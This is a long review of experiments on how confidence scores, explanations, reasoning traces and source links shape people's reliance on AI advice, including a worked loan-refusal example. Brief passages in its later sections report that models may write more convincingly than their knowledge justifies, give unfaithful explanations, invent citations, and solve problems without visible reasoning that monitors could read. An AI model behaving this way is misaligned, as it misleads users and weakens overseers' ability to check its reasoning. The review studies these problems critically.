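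Among people shown the reversed score, 44 percent got no more than 60 percent of their judgments right over the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15 percent in the other groups. Most of that 44 percent stopped believing the high scores but came to treat the score as meaningless, when they could have done well by believing the opposite of what it indicated.

Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a simple equation:

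log(v / (1 - v)) = b + s × log(c / (1 - c))

Here c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the chance of being right that a person infers from it. The term b represents general trust in the AI, and s represents how strongly the person responds to the score. After each round, both b and s change in proportion to how wrong the person's expectation was. People began with a b of about 0.6, so they read a score of 50 percent as about 65 percent. With typical final values of b, they read the same score as about a 13 percent chance of being right from the overconfident AI and a 92 percent chance from the underconfident one. Learning the reversed score required s to become negative, but among people who failed to learn it, s stopped near zero.

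These were unusually good conditions for learning. Right and wrong answers had very different scores, whereas in the earlier experiments the language models' own confidence separated them much less cleanly. Participants also found out immediately whether they were right, which people outside an experiment often don't.

Developers can instead correct a score before anyone sees it. Nizri and colleagues tested whether this changes what people do. In one experiment, 150 people saw a model's predicted chance of rain for each of 20 days and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people acted as loan officers and saw the predicted chance that each borrower would repay. Correcting the scores reduced calibration error from about 9 points to 1 for rain, and from 6 to 1 for loans. But people's choices followed the corrected scores no more closely than the original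 ones. The original errors were fairly small, so people may not have had much to notice.

A second correction had more effect. It came from prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people weigh risks. On this account, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. The perceived weight of a probability p is:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 - p)^γ)^(1/γ)

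Nizri and colleagues used a γ of 0.71, a value estimated from Americans' choices. At that value, a stated 90 percent feels like about 79 percent, and a stated 10 percent feels like about 17. Their correction reverses this, so a true chance of 80 percent appears as roughly 90. When they applied it to the calibrated scores, people's choices followed the model's predictions significantly more closely in both experiments, but ratings of trust didn't change.

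People can follow predictions more closely without making better decisions. Whether to cancel a picnic at a 60 percent chance of rain depends on how much a person minds getting wet. The correction also pushes numbers towards 0 and 100, and people may respond more extremely simply because the numbers are more extreme. More seriously, the displayed score is no longer calibrated, so anyone who takes the 90 percent literally, or passes it on, will overstate the risk.

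Nizri and colleagues cite experiments by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which making an AI look more confident than it was improved people's final accuracy. This could happen when people give good advice too little weight, as they did in the datasets Berger and colleagues analysed. But exaggerating the AI's confidence would also make its mistakes more persuasive, and it would stop helping if people learned to discount the exaggeration as quickly as Li and Steyvers' participants did.

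### Words, numbers and the cost of admitting doubt

People find verbal expressions of doubt natural. Kim and colleagues note that people often prefer them to numbers, which even experts misinterpret. But words are vague, and small changes in wording can matter. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports, for many opening phrases, how often people in a simulated trivia task relied on the answer that followed.

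| Opening phrase | How often people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All of these percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase, so the smaller differences mean little, but the broad pattern is clear. People almost never relied on an answer that began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's". In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants agreed with 73 percent of the answers that began with a similar phrase. Agreement includes answers people would have reached anyway, and the medical answers came with explanations and links. Even so, a developer can't assume that "I'm not sure" will have the same effect in different products.

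Numbers avoid some of this vagueness, and lay people may handle them better than their trouble with definitions suggests. In *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, LeClerc describes a small body of research in which non-experts used probabilities in weather forecasts effectively. None of the AI experiments here gave one group an estimate in words and a comparable group the same estimate in numbers, so they don't show which is better. Adding how often the system is right on similar questions, as in "fairly sure (right about 8 times in 10 on questions like this)", would at least make the verbal phrase checkable.

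Organisations often worry that admitting doubt will make people trust them less. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested how the public reacts to uncertainty about facts in the news, such as unemployment figures. Trust fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range.

The evidence on AI is mixed. In Kim and colleagues' study, first-person expressions of doubt made participants less inclined to use the AI again but didn't significantly change their beliefs about its competence and honesty. One participant complained that the AI was "very non-committal". In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, showing confidence scores made people choose the AI's predictions more often overall, because high scores increased this tendency more than low scores reduced it. Some loss of trust may also be deserved, since an AI that gets half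 of its medical answers wrong ought to lose some users.

Developers still have a reason to make chatbots sound sure. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training may already do this. Companies adjust language models using people's ratings of their answers, and raters tend to prefer longer, more detailed answers, so models may learn to write more convincingly than their knowledge justifies. A company that trained its chatbot to admit doubt could make its users more accurate but lose some of them.

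## Explanations of single predictions

A confidence score gives people no reason to believe or doubt an answer. An explanation is meant to give one, so that people can reject an answer if the reason behind it is poor. Chatbots can write out their own reasons, which raises separate problems. Predictive systems, which sort cases or estimate quantities, mostly come with one of five kinds of explanation.

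| Kind | What the reader sees | What the reader may conclude | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature weights | A number or bar for each fact about the case | How far each fact moved this prediction up or down | That the fact causes the outcome |
| Highlighted words | Colour on some words of a text | Which words influenced the prediction | That the other words don't matter |
| Heat map | Colour over parts of a picture | Which parts influenced the prediction | That the model is right because it looked in the right place |
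| Similar examples | Past cases and how they turned out | Which cases the system treats as similar | That they are alike in the ways that matter |
| Counterfactual | A change that would have altered the result | One change that would have been enough | That the facts it mentions mattered most |

LIME and SHAP are common methods of calculating feature weights. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a case, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. SHAP divides the gap between the model's prediction for the case and its average prediction among the facts the model used. Both methods describe the model's behaviour, so a large weight doesn't show that a fact causes anything outside the model. Suppose a lender's model favours people with a landline because settled older customers had landlines and usually repaid. The landline may have a large weight,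 but installing one wouldn't make anybody more likely to repay.

One way to make a heat map is to cover one patch of a picture at a time and record how much the prediction changes. If a system that inspects circuit boards highlights a connector, the inspector can conclude that the connector influenced the prediction. The highlight doesn't show what, if anything, is wrong with the connector, because a reflection there could have caused the prediction. People may still assume the system has found a real fault, because a human expert who examines the right spot usually knows what she is doing.

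People can make a comparable mistake when they are shown similar examples. A skin checker might display five earlier photographs that resemble the new one, all of moles that turned out to be harmless. A user could conclude that the new mole is harmless too, but the photographs may be similar only in lighting or skin tone, which have no bearing on whether the mole is cancer.

### One refused loan

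Suppose Maya applies for a loan. The lender's model starts with 60 points, adds 1 for every £1,000 of income, and subtracts 2 for every £1,000 of debt and 16 for every payment missed in the past year. It approves anyone with at least 60 points. Maya earns £30,000, owes £12,000 and has one missed payment on record, so she scores 60 + 30 - 24 - 16 = 50, and the lender refuses the loan.

Maya never sees the formula. Her letter contains only a counterfactual: "You would have been approved if your income had been £32,000 and your debts £8,000." The software produced this sentence by searching the changes Maya could still make for the smallest one that would have led to approval.

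| Conclusion | Does it follow? | The facts in Maya's case |
|---|---|---|
| With those figures and nothing else different, the model would have approved her | Yes | She would have scored 60 |
| An income of £32,000 would have been enough by itself | No, the letter rules this out | She would have scored 52 |
| Income and debts counted most against her | The letter doesn't settle it | The missed payment counted more |
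| She had no other way to get approved | The letter doesn't settle it | Repaying £5,000 of debt would have been enough |
| She will get the loan next year if she makes these changes | The letter doesn't settle it | The lender may change its model first |
| The refusal was correct | The letter doesn't settle it | The missed payment may be someone else's |

Maya can rule out the income-only change because the letter gives the smallest change that works. If the higher income alone had been enough, the letter would not have included a change to her debts. But "smallest" depends on how the software measures a change. Here it squares each change, in thousands of pounds, and adds the squares, which gives 2² + 4² = 20 for the combination in the letter and 5² = 25 for repaying £5,000. If it had added the pounds without squaring them, the totals would have been £6,000 for the combination and £5,000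 for the repayment, so the letter would have suggested the repayment, which Maya might have preferred.

Feature weights would have shown Maya how much each factor contributed to her low score. Suppose the average applicant earns £36,000, owes £8,000 and has 0.25 missed payments, which makes an average score of 76. Maya scored 26 points lower. Her missed payment accounts for 12 of those points, her debts for 8 and her income for 6. The counterfactual left out the missed payment, the largest factor, because nobody can undo one. However, the weights wouldn't show how much Maya would have to change to be approved.

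Xuan and colleagues tested similar inferences about health risks instead of loans. One counterfactual explanation was that a person would have been rated low-risk with a glucose level of 150 and a body mass index (BMI) of 30. Participants judged whether statements were true, false or impossible to infer. When the explanation was enough to tell whether a statement was true or false, such as one about whether lowering BMI alone would have been enough, 53 percent answered correctly, compared with the third expected from guessing. Only 39 percent recognised that the explanation didn't show whether glucose and BMI were the most influential factors.

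That 39 percent was the best result for any of the four kinds of explanation in the study. More people (68 percent) correctly read a bar chart of how much the model relied on each factor overall, but they were worse at recognising what the chart left out. It showed how much each factor mattered but not whether a higher value raised or lowered the predicted risk, yet many people marked statements that a higher value would raise it as true or false. Some of them may have relied on prior knowledge, since most people have heard that a high BMI is bad for health. The results don't show whether they did this or misread the chart.

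Participants were also reluctant to answer that they couldn't tell. This was the right answer to four of the eight questions, but they chose it less than twice on average. Participants who did well on questions about what the explanations conveyed were no better at recognizing what the explanations left out.

Xuan and colleagues suggest combining explanations so that each supplies information the others leave out. Maya's letter would have done this if it had also listed the weights. The researchers didn't test this suggestion, and giving people more information can have drawbacks.

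### The experiments that lowered expectations

By 2020, several studies had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in these studies the AI alone was more accurate than people using its advice. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people with the AI's help were right about 75 percent of the time, while the AI alone was right 87 percent of the time. In such a study, an explanation that made people accept more advice would have improved their accuracy, even if it also made them less careful.

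Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive, or answered 20 logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). Everyone with AI help saw the AI's answer and a confidence score. Some also saw an explanation: highlighted text for the reviews, or a short written argument for the logic questions. Each version of each task had about 100 participants.

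On the beer reviews, people were right 82 percent of the time on their own, 89 percent with the AI's answer and confidence score, and 88 percent when highlighted words were added. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other tasks either. But they did make people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right, so they tended to help when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong.

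On book reviews, however, highlights improved accuracy by about 5 percent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people found most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews obvious and learned to rely on it less.

The explanations did little to help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Highlights on a cheerful opening sentence could lead someone to stop reading before a negative ending. For the logic questions, one of the researchers wrote an argument for every wrong option in the same style as the explanation of the correct one, so readers had to work through the question to tell them apart. Few people seem to have done this. In the comments the researchers analysed, 42 percent of people mentioned using the explanations, but only 5 percent described using them to check the AI's reasoning.

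*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a model simple enough to display in full is safer. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats. Everyone who had the model's help saw the same predicted prices, and some also saw how the model calculated each one, including the $350,000 it added for every bathroom. The model used either two or eight facts about each flat.

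People who saw the calculation a model used to price flats from two facts were the best at guessing its predictions, so they had learned how it worked. They didn't follow those predictions any more closely than other people did, though doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate. For a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the model's price was much too high because it didn't account for the unusual combination. People who could see the calculation gave estimates closer to this price than people who couldn't.

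The researchers had invented that flat, so there was no true price to compare estimates with. But the result for a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms supports the same conclusion. People who saw the sum estimated its sale price less accurately than people who saw only the prediction, and people with no model were more accurate than both groups.

A second experiment with lower prices produced similar results. In the fourth experiment, some people saw a note pointing out that the flat was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the sum essentially disappeared. This suggests that the extra figures had distracted people from the flat. The finding is also a reason to be careful about adding a table of weights to Maya's letter.

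People may respond to being given a reason even when the reason is empty. In a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, someone asked to go ahead of others at a photocopier "because I have to make copies". This worked about as well as a real reason when the job was small, but no better than giving no reason when it was large. In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues tested the idea with 30 people and an app that recommended food. Empty explanations produced about as much trust as real ones. A study that small could easily have missed a difference, but it shows why experiments on explanations should include an empty one for comparison.

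### More confidence, no more accuracy

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. In the study, 27 people were given up to 16 visual puzzles, which were patterns with one panel missing. They first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own, then saw an explanation and could change their answer again. The explanation was either a heat map or text written by a language model. The screen showed the AI's past accuracy as about 76 percent.

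| Stage | Right answers | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the AI's answer | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After seeing the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After seeing the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Explanations made people more confident but not more accurate. Accuracy fell by one percentage point after the explanation, but that is well within chance variation and is not evidence that explanations made people less accurate. Confidence had also been a poor guide to accuracy at the previous stage, when accuracy rose by almost 13 points and confidence barely changed. If the AI was as accurate on these puzzles as the screen stated, people would have done far better by accepting all its answers.

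Some of the extra confidence may have come from looking at the puzzle for longer. The explanation always came last, and no group had a third chance to answer without one.

A larger experiment by the same researchers avoids this problem. They divided 100 people into five groups, one of which worked without AI, and gave the others an AI that was right on 60 percent of the puzzles. People without the AI got 25 percent right, and people who saw its answer got between 54 and 61 percent, depending on what was shown with it. Adding heat maps, written explanations or probabilities did not significantly improve on the answer alone. People who saw written explanations solved only 16 percent of the puzzles that the AI got wrong, compared with 38 percent for people who saw its probabilities, though differences between the groups fell just short of significance.

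In the 2026 experiment *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, AI-written captions for explanation charts raised people's ratings of their understanding and trust, but the experiment didn't test accuracy. Its 128 participants saw seven charts, such as LIME weights for heart attack risk and a heat map of a circuit board, each with and without a caption by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. With captions, average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, and trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. The gains were about the same among the 75 people who passed every attention check, and a smaller study with an older language model found the same pattern.

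This is good evidence that captions make charts feel clearer, but the study did not test whether participants understood the charts correctly. The paper acknowledges that the results are equally consistent with real understanding and with an illusion of it.

The increase in trust is even harder to interpret, because participants never had to tell a right prediction from a wrong one.

The captions could also have raised trust without explaining anything. The researchers told the language model to end each caption with how the chart helps real users, and to include any relevant improvements in accuracy. The caption for the circuit board ended with the statement that heat maps had raised the share of defects inspectors found from 82 to 93 percent. A reader might trust the prediction more because of that sentence alone.

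A stronger test would include some wrong predictions, questions about what each chart does not establish, and a caption that sounds helpful but contains no information. The paper recommends comprehension checks and error-detection tasks before anyone uses such captions where the stakes are high.

### When the reader can check

The inspectors in that caption took part in earlier experiments by Senoner and colleagues, who found that heat maps improved people's performance in factory inspection and medical imaging. An inspector who sees a yellow patch can check whether something is missing or crooked on the component beneath it. She doesn't have to search the whole board or trust the model's prediction without checking it.

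Fok and Weld argue from cases like this that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that how well it describes the model's workings matters much less. For example, a line drawn through a maze is a useful explanation because anyone can follow it and see whether it reaches the exit, without knowing how the software found the route.

This accounts for some of the disappointing results. A beer review takes seconds to read, so highlights save little work, and people who skim only the highlighted words don't check the AI's prediction against the full review.

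Bansal and colleagues found that explaining answers to LSAT logic questions with short arguments didn't help, and suspected that checking the explanations takes too much effort. In a third experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave 80 people ten LSAT questions and an AI that answered six of them correctly.

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Right answers overall | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong |
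|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Language model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

People who were given the language model's explanations accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were the only group to score above the AI's own 60 percent. Explanations are supposed to have this effect, and the result counts against any claim that they only persuade.

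Readers can compare a written argument with a written puzzle, which fits Fok and Weld's account. That can't be the whole reason, because the experts' explanations from Bansal and colleagues' study were also written arguments and helped much less. Each group also had only 20 people, and even the best group failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

Readers have no way to verify many predictions. For example, nobody can tell from a loan applicant's file whether the applicant will repay the loan over the next five years. Fok and Weld accept that this limits how much any explanation can help with such decisions.

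Their argument may be a little too strict, because a reader can sometimes recognise a bad reason without knowing the right answer. Bansal and colleagues mention a model that had learned to treat a history of asthma as lowering the risk of death from pneumonia. This pattern made medical experts suspicious, although they couldn't know which patients would die. Asthma patients had probably survived more often because hospitals treated them more intensively. But the experts saw a display that described the whole model, and they needed medical knowledge to see that something was wrong. A patient who saw only her own risk score and a short list of factors might have believed that her asthma made her safer.

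### Reasons to contest a decision

The lender has already made its decision, so Maya has no advice to accept or reject. She wants to know whether the lender made a mistake and whether she can get the decision changed. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues similarly note that a regulator investigating why someone was denied a loan may need a different approach from an engineer fixing the model or a manager using it.

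The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In 2017, Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations for such decisions, partly to give people grounds to contest the decisions.

For that purpose, the sentence in Maya's letter is a poor explanation, even though it is true. Suppose the missed payment belongs to another customer with the same name. Correcting the record would raise her score to 66 and get her the loan, but the letter doesn't mention missed payments, so she has no reason to check. A list of feature weights, with the data behind them, would have shown her the error. If the record is accurate and she only wants to improve her score for next year, the letter's counterfactual is more useful.

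Reliance experiments measure how often people agree with AI advice and how accurate their decisions are. To find out whether explanations help people contest decisions, researchers would have to measure how often people notice wrong data or an unlawful reason, whether they appeal, and how often justified appeals succeed. An explanation could fail to improve anyone's reliance on AI advice and still help a rejected applicant get a loan. The weak results from reliance experiments therefore don't show whether explanations help people who want to appeal.

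An organisation that expects appeals also has a motive to choose flattering explanations. Xuan and colleagues describe research that made an unfair model look fair by imitating its decisions with a simpler model that appeared fair, then explaining the simpler model. Maya couldn't detect this from a letter about her own case. An investigator would need access to the lender's model, or to enough of its decisions to check whether they fit the stated reasons.

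## Reasoning traces and citations from language models

A language model can write reasons for any answer it gives, including a wrong one. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil. The answer is no, because Brazil has about 213 million of the continent's 440 million people, or 48 percent. A chatbot that wrongly answers yes can still add a fluent paragraph about Brazil's population and a list of links. A reader who doesn't know the figures has to decide how much to rely on that paragraph and those links.

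### What users see beside an answer

Some products show the full reasoning trace. Traces from R1, a model made by the Chinese company DeepSeek, are available to users and read like someone thinking aloud. In one that Palod and colleagues reprint, the model works through an integral, stops with "But wait" to derive a rule again, and chooses the right option. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic instead show users what seems to be a summary of the trace. A summary can omit the step where the reasoning went wrong, and users can't check it against the full trace.

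Most chatbot answers also come with an explanation of why the answer is right. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, point out that the explanation supports the answer but doesn't necessarily reflect how the model reached it. For example, when preparing their experiment, they asked ChatGPT to explain why the correct answer to each of 12 factual questions was correct, then why the incorrect answer was correct, and they got a usable argument every time.

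Many chatbots add links to sources. A working link shows that a page exists, but not that the page supports the sentence beside it or that the model used the page to produce the answer. Liu and colleagues, cited by Kim and colleagues, evaluated popular AI search engines and found that inaccurate sources and unsupported statements were frequent.

### Why a trace isn't a reliable record

Researchers call a trace or explanation faithful if it reflects how the model produced its answer. A maths teacher can usually assume that a pupil followed the steps in their written working, but it is less safe to assume this of a language model. Palod and colleagues cite research in which the correctness of a trace was only loosely related to whether the answer was correct, and other work showing that models can answer correctly even when their traces mean nothing to a human reader.

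Readers can't easily spot an unfaithful explanation. Palod and colleagues describe an experiment by Sharma and colleagues in which people saw explanations in isolation. They rated answers equally trustworthy whether the explanations were unfaithful or genuine.

Traces can still be informative. Models often do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps, so the text may contain work that the answer depends on. But this reason for reading traces is getting weaker. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026), by an OpenAI team, reports that models with stronger initial training, which predict text more accurately, reason better without writing anything down, and that later training can make models better at controlling what their written reasoning contains. Both abilities could make traces less revealing, but the team calls them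 imperfect proxies, and they don't directly measure how faithful any trace is.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a December report from the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers the same trend of models solving hard problems without visible reasoning. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, the institute found that without written working, GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong contest student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

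Readers can check a reasoning trace as an argument, but they can't assume that it describes what happened inside the model. The argument may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether the answer is right, if they can follow it and notice what it leaves out.

### When people know something the AI doesn't

People often have information that an AI lacks. For example, hiring software may have only a candidate's CV, while the manager has also interviewed the candidate. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested whether people still use such information after seeing an AI's reasoning.

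Chen and colleagues had 752 participants play hiring managers. In the first 20 rounds, participants saw each candidate's education and experience ratings, both from 1 to 5. In the next 20, they also saw a rating for personality fit, which stood for what a manager might learn by meeting the candidate. The AI never saw this rating, and the researchers told participants so. Personality fit also mattered most, because the formula that determined whether hiring a candidate was correct weighted it at 1.5, experience at 1.2 and education at 1.

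Participants learned from 10 past decisions. For each new candidate, they decided alone, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision, earning 7.5 cents each time they were right. One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking. Another saw brief reasoning, and a third saw a longer version with three arguments for the same recommendation.

| What people saw | Agreement with the AI, rounds 1 to 20 | Agreement with the AI, rounds 21 to 40 | Gain in accuracy between the two halves |
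|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief reasoning | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Long reasoning | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

All three groups used the personality rating and became much more accurate. But those who saw reasoning departed from the AI less often and gained less from what they knew. The differences are small but, with this many participants, unlikely to be due to chance.

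The gains in the last column depend on where each group started. Chen and colleagues report that seeing the reasoning made people slightly more accurate in the first half, when following the AI was usually sensible, so those groups had less to gain. A gain 3 points smaller therefore doesn't mean that people with long reasoning were 3 points less accurate in the second half. The agreement figures for that half are better evidence that reasoning drew people towards the AI, because they don't depend on the starting point.

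The length of the reasoning made no detectable difference to agreement. This surprised Chen and colleagues, since research on persuasion generally finds that more elaborate arguments are more convincing. Part of the reason may be that they displayed the text at 20 words a second, several times faster than most people read, so some participants may have responded more to the presence of reasoning than to its content.

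Participants never learned whether their decisions were right, and the correct answers came from an invented formula. A real recruiter might trust her own impression of a candidate more than the participants did, or might defer more to an AI that uses the language of her profession.

### Exam problems most people couldn't solve

The school leavers in Palod and colleagues' study had little to go on except the AI's answer and whatever came with it, whereas participants in the hiring experiment had an independent reason to overrule the AI. Each school leaver received eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, along with DeepSeek R1's answers, four of which were correct. They judged whether each answer was right and could earn 25 cents for each correct judgment.

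The study had five groups of 25 people. One group saw the answer alone, one saw the full trace, and one saw a summary of the trace. A fourth saw an argument that the answer was right, and the fifth saw arguments for and against it. A different model wrote these arguments after DeepSeek R1 had answered.

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only the two-sided text helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this. The d' values in the table, which measure how well people told the two apart, were calculated from the acceptance rates they report.

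| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

People who saw the trace accepted more answers than people who saw the answer alone, but nearly all the extra acceptances were of right answers. They told right answers from wrong ones about as well as people who saw both sides of the argument, and both groups had an overall accuracy of 60.4 percent. Other figures in the paper, for precision and recall, imply that people accepted about 53 percent of wrong answers with the answer alone and 55 percent with the trace. Those figures give a d' of 0.19 for the answer alone and 0.57 with the trace, so the comparison hardly changes.

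With either the two-sided text or the summary, people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than with the answer alone, though the summary's effect on wrong answers was small. The paper describes only the two-sided text as having both effects.

The paper's main measure, "false trust", has a similar problem. It is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Palod and colleagues write in their introduction that traces and one-sided arguments increased false trust, but in their results it was highest among people who saw the answer alone (47.3 percent). It was lower in every other group, including those who saw the trace (41.9 percent) and the one-sided argument (43.9 percent).

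With 25 people per group, the study is too small to replace the old ranking with a new one. Each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so two groups would have to differ by about 14 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The two-sided text beat the answer alone by only 7 points. The trace's advantage in d' over the answer alone was 0.4, with a margin of error of about 0.5. These calculations also understate the uncertainty, because they treat four judgments by one person as if they came from four people. Detecting a 7-point difference reliably would take roughly 180 people per group.

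The clearest difference was in how often people accepted right answers, which was about 15 points higher with the trace than with the answer alone. That is only just outside the margin of error, and it is one of many possible comparisons. The results are consistent with traces helping people who can't solve a problem themselves, but also with traces making little difference to their judgment.

This doesn't conflict with the hiring experiment. An exam candidate who is stuck can look for steps in the trace that match what they learned at school, whereas the hiring managers already had the most important fact, and the AI couldn't use it in its reasoning.

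### What people think the text shows

Palod and colleagues also asked after each problem whether the text had helped participants understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83 percent of the one-sided arguments but only 56.5 percent of the traces. The traces came from DeepSeek R1, the model that produced the answers, while the one-sided arguments came from a different model and so couldn't have described how R1 reached its answers. People seem to have judged the text by how clearly it explained the problem, which is a poor way to learn how the AI reached its answer.

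People accepted the answer 87 percent of the time when they found the trace helpful and 36 percent of the time when they found it unhelpful, but their judgments were right more often when they found it unhelpful (67 percent, compared with 56 percent). A persuasive trace may make people less critical, or a muddled trace may be a sign of a wrong answer that readers were right to distrust. The study can't separate these explanations because perceived helpfulness was not randomly assigned.

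In the two-sided text, the case against an answer can be too general, a weakness that the averages don't show. In the integral example, where the AI was right, this case mostly listed mistakes that someone could make, such as misapplying a rule or getting a sign wrong, and didn't identify any in the solution. Such doubts would apply to almost any answer, so they might make readers more cautious without helping them judge the particular answer. An objection that points to a specific faulty step would be much more useful, but the model has to find the fault first.

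### Missing steps and a confident tone

A trace works as an argument only if readers notice when the argument is bad. In *Critical or Compliant*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people whether an AI's reasoning contained an error. Each person saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the reasoning behind the verdict. Some explanations were sound, but in others the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction or invented a detail.

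People reported an error in 69 percent of explanations with a contradiction and 66 percent of those with an invented detail, but only 39 percent of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5 percent of sound explanations, so some of the apparent detections were probably guesses.

A missing step is harder to spot than a contradiction because nothing in the text marks it. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some readers may have noticed a gap but thought the step too obvious to need stating. Omissions still matter in practice, because they were the most common fault the researchers found in explanations from six current models. They are a particular concern in summaries of reasoning traces, which leave out steps by design. A reader can't tell from a summary whether a step is missing because it was routine or because the model never justified it.

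People who missed a planted fault trusted the AI almost as much as people who had seen sound reasoning (3.12 and 3.23 out of 7), while those who reported the fault averaged 1.99. People who agreed with the verdict were also somewhat less likely to report a fault. Agreement may make people read less carefully, but noticing a fault could just as plausibly make them agree less.

Park and colleagues also varied the tone. They added phrases such as "without doubt" to some explanations and words such as "might" to others.

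| Tone of the explanation | People who reported an error | Average trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 2.70 |

Confident wording made people less likely to report an error but did not detectably change their trust. The paper calls this a drop in error detection, which may be an overstatement. The average for the flawed explanations alone would be about 58 percent, so the figures in the table must include the sound explanations too. Some of the drop could therefore come from people wrongly reporting fewer errors in sound explanations. Park and colleagues found that the effect was strongest for missing steps, which suggests that confident wording also led people to miss some real faults.

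Being asked whether the reasoning contained an error probably made people more alert than usual, since nobody asks them that when they read a chatbot's reasoning at home. Moral verdicts are also hard to check, and a contradiction in a sum or a set of dates might be easier to find.

### Sources, and explanations that undo their benefit

Unlike a trace, links let people check an answer against material the model didn't write. Sunnie Kim, who led the earlier experiment on phrases such as "I'm not sure", also led a study of links and explanations with 308 people. Participants answered eight difficult questions, such as the one about Brazil, with help from an AI called Theta that was right on half of them. Each answer came alone, with an explanation, with three clickable sources, or with both.

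| What came with the answer | People agreed when it was right | People agreed when it was wrong | Confidence when it was wrong (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.92 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.47 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.43 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.61 |

In the top row, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. Kim and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible.

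Explanations made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. Sources made them more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones, as a useful transparency artifact should. But adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the benefit on wrong answers. People then agreed with 76.9 percent of wrong answers, almost as many as when they saw the answer alone. Chatbots usually explain their answers, so the last row, which combines sources with an explanation, is the closest to ordinary use.

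People opened at least one source only 22 to 28 percent of the time. Some of those who did found that the page contradicted the answer, and 45 participants wrote that they followed the sources in such cases. Others took the links themselves as a sign of credibility. This may be why sources made people more confident even when the AI was wrong, although people agreed with it less often.

The sources in this experiment were also unusually good. Kim and colleagues took them from the search engine Perplexity and found that all were real and relevant, and that they tended to be accurate. Less reliable links could have the opposite effect. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) cites experimental work in which citations increased trust even when they only weakly supported the answer. Readers who don't open a link can't tell whether the page is relevant, so they can be reassured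 by an irrelevant one too.

Even trained professionals don't always check the citations an AI system gives them. Biswas and Lin cite *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a US federal court sanctioned lawyers who had submitted court decisions invented by an AI system. Searching a legal database would have shown that the decisions didn't exist.

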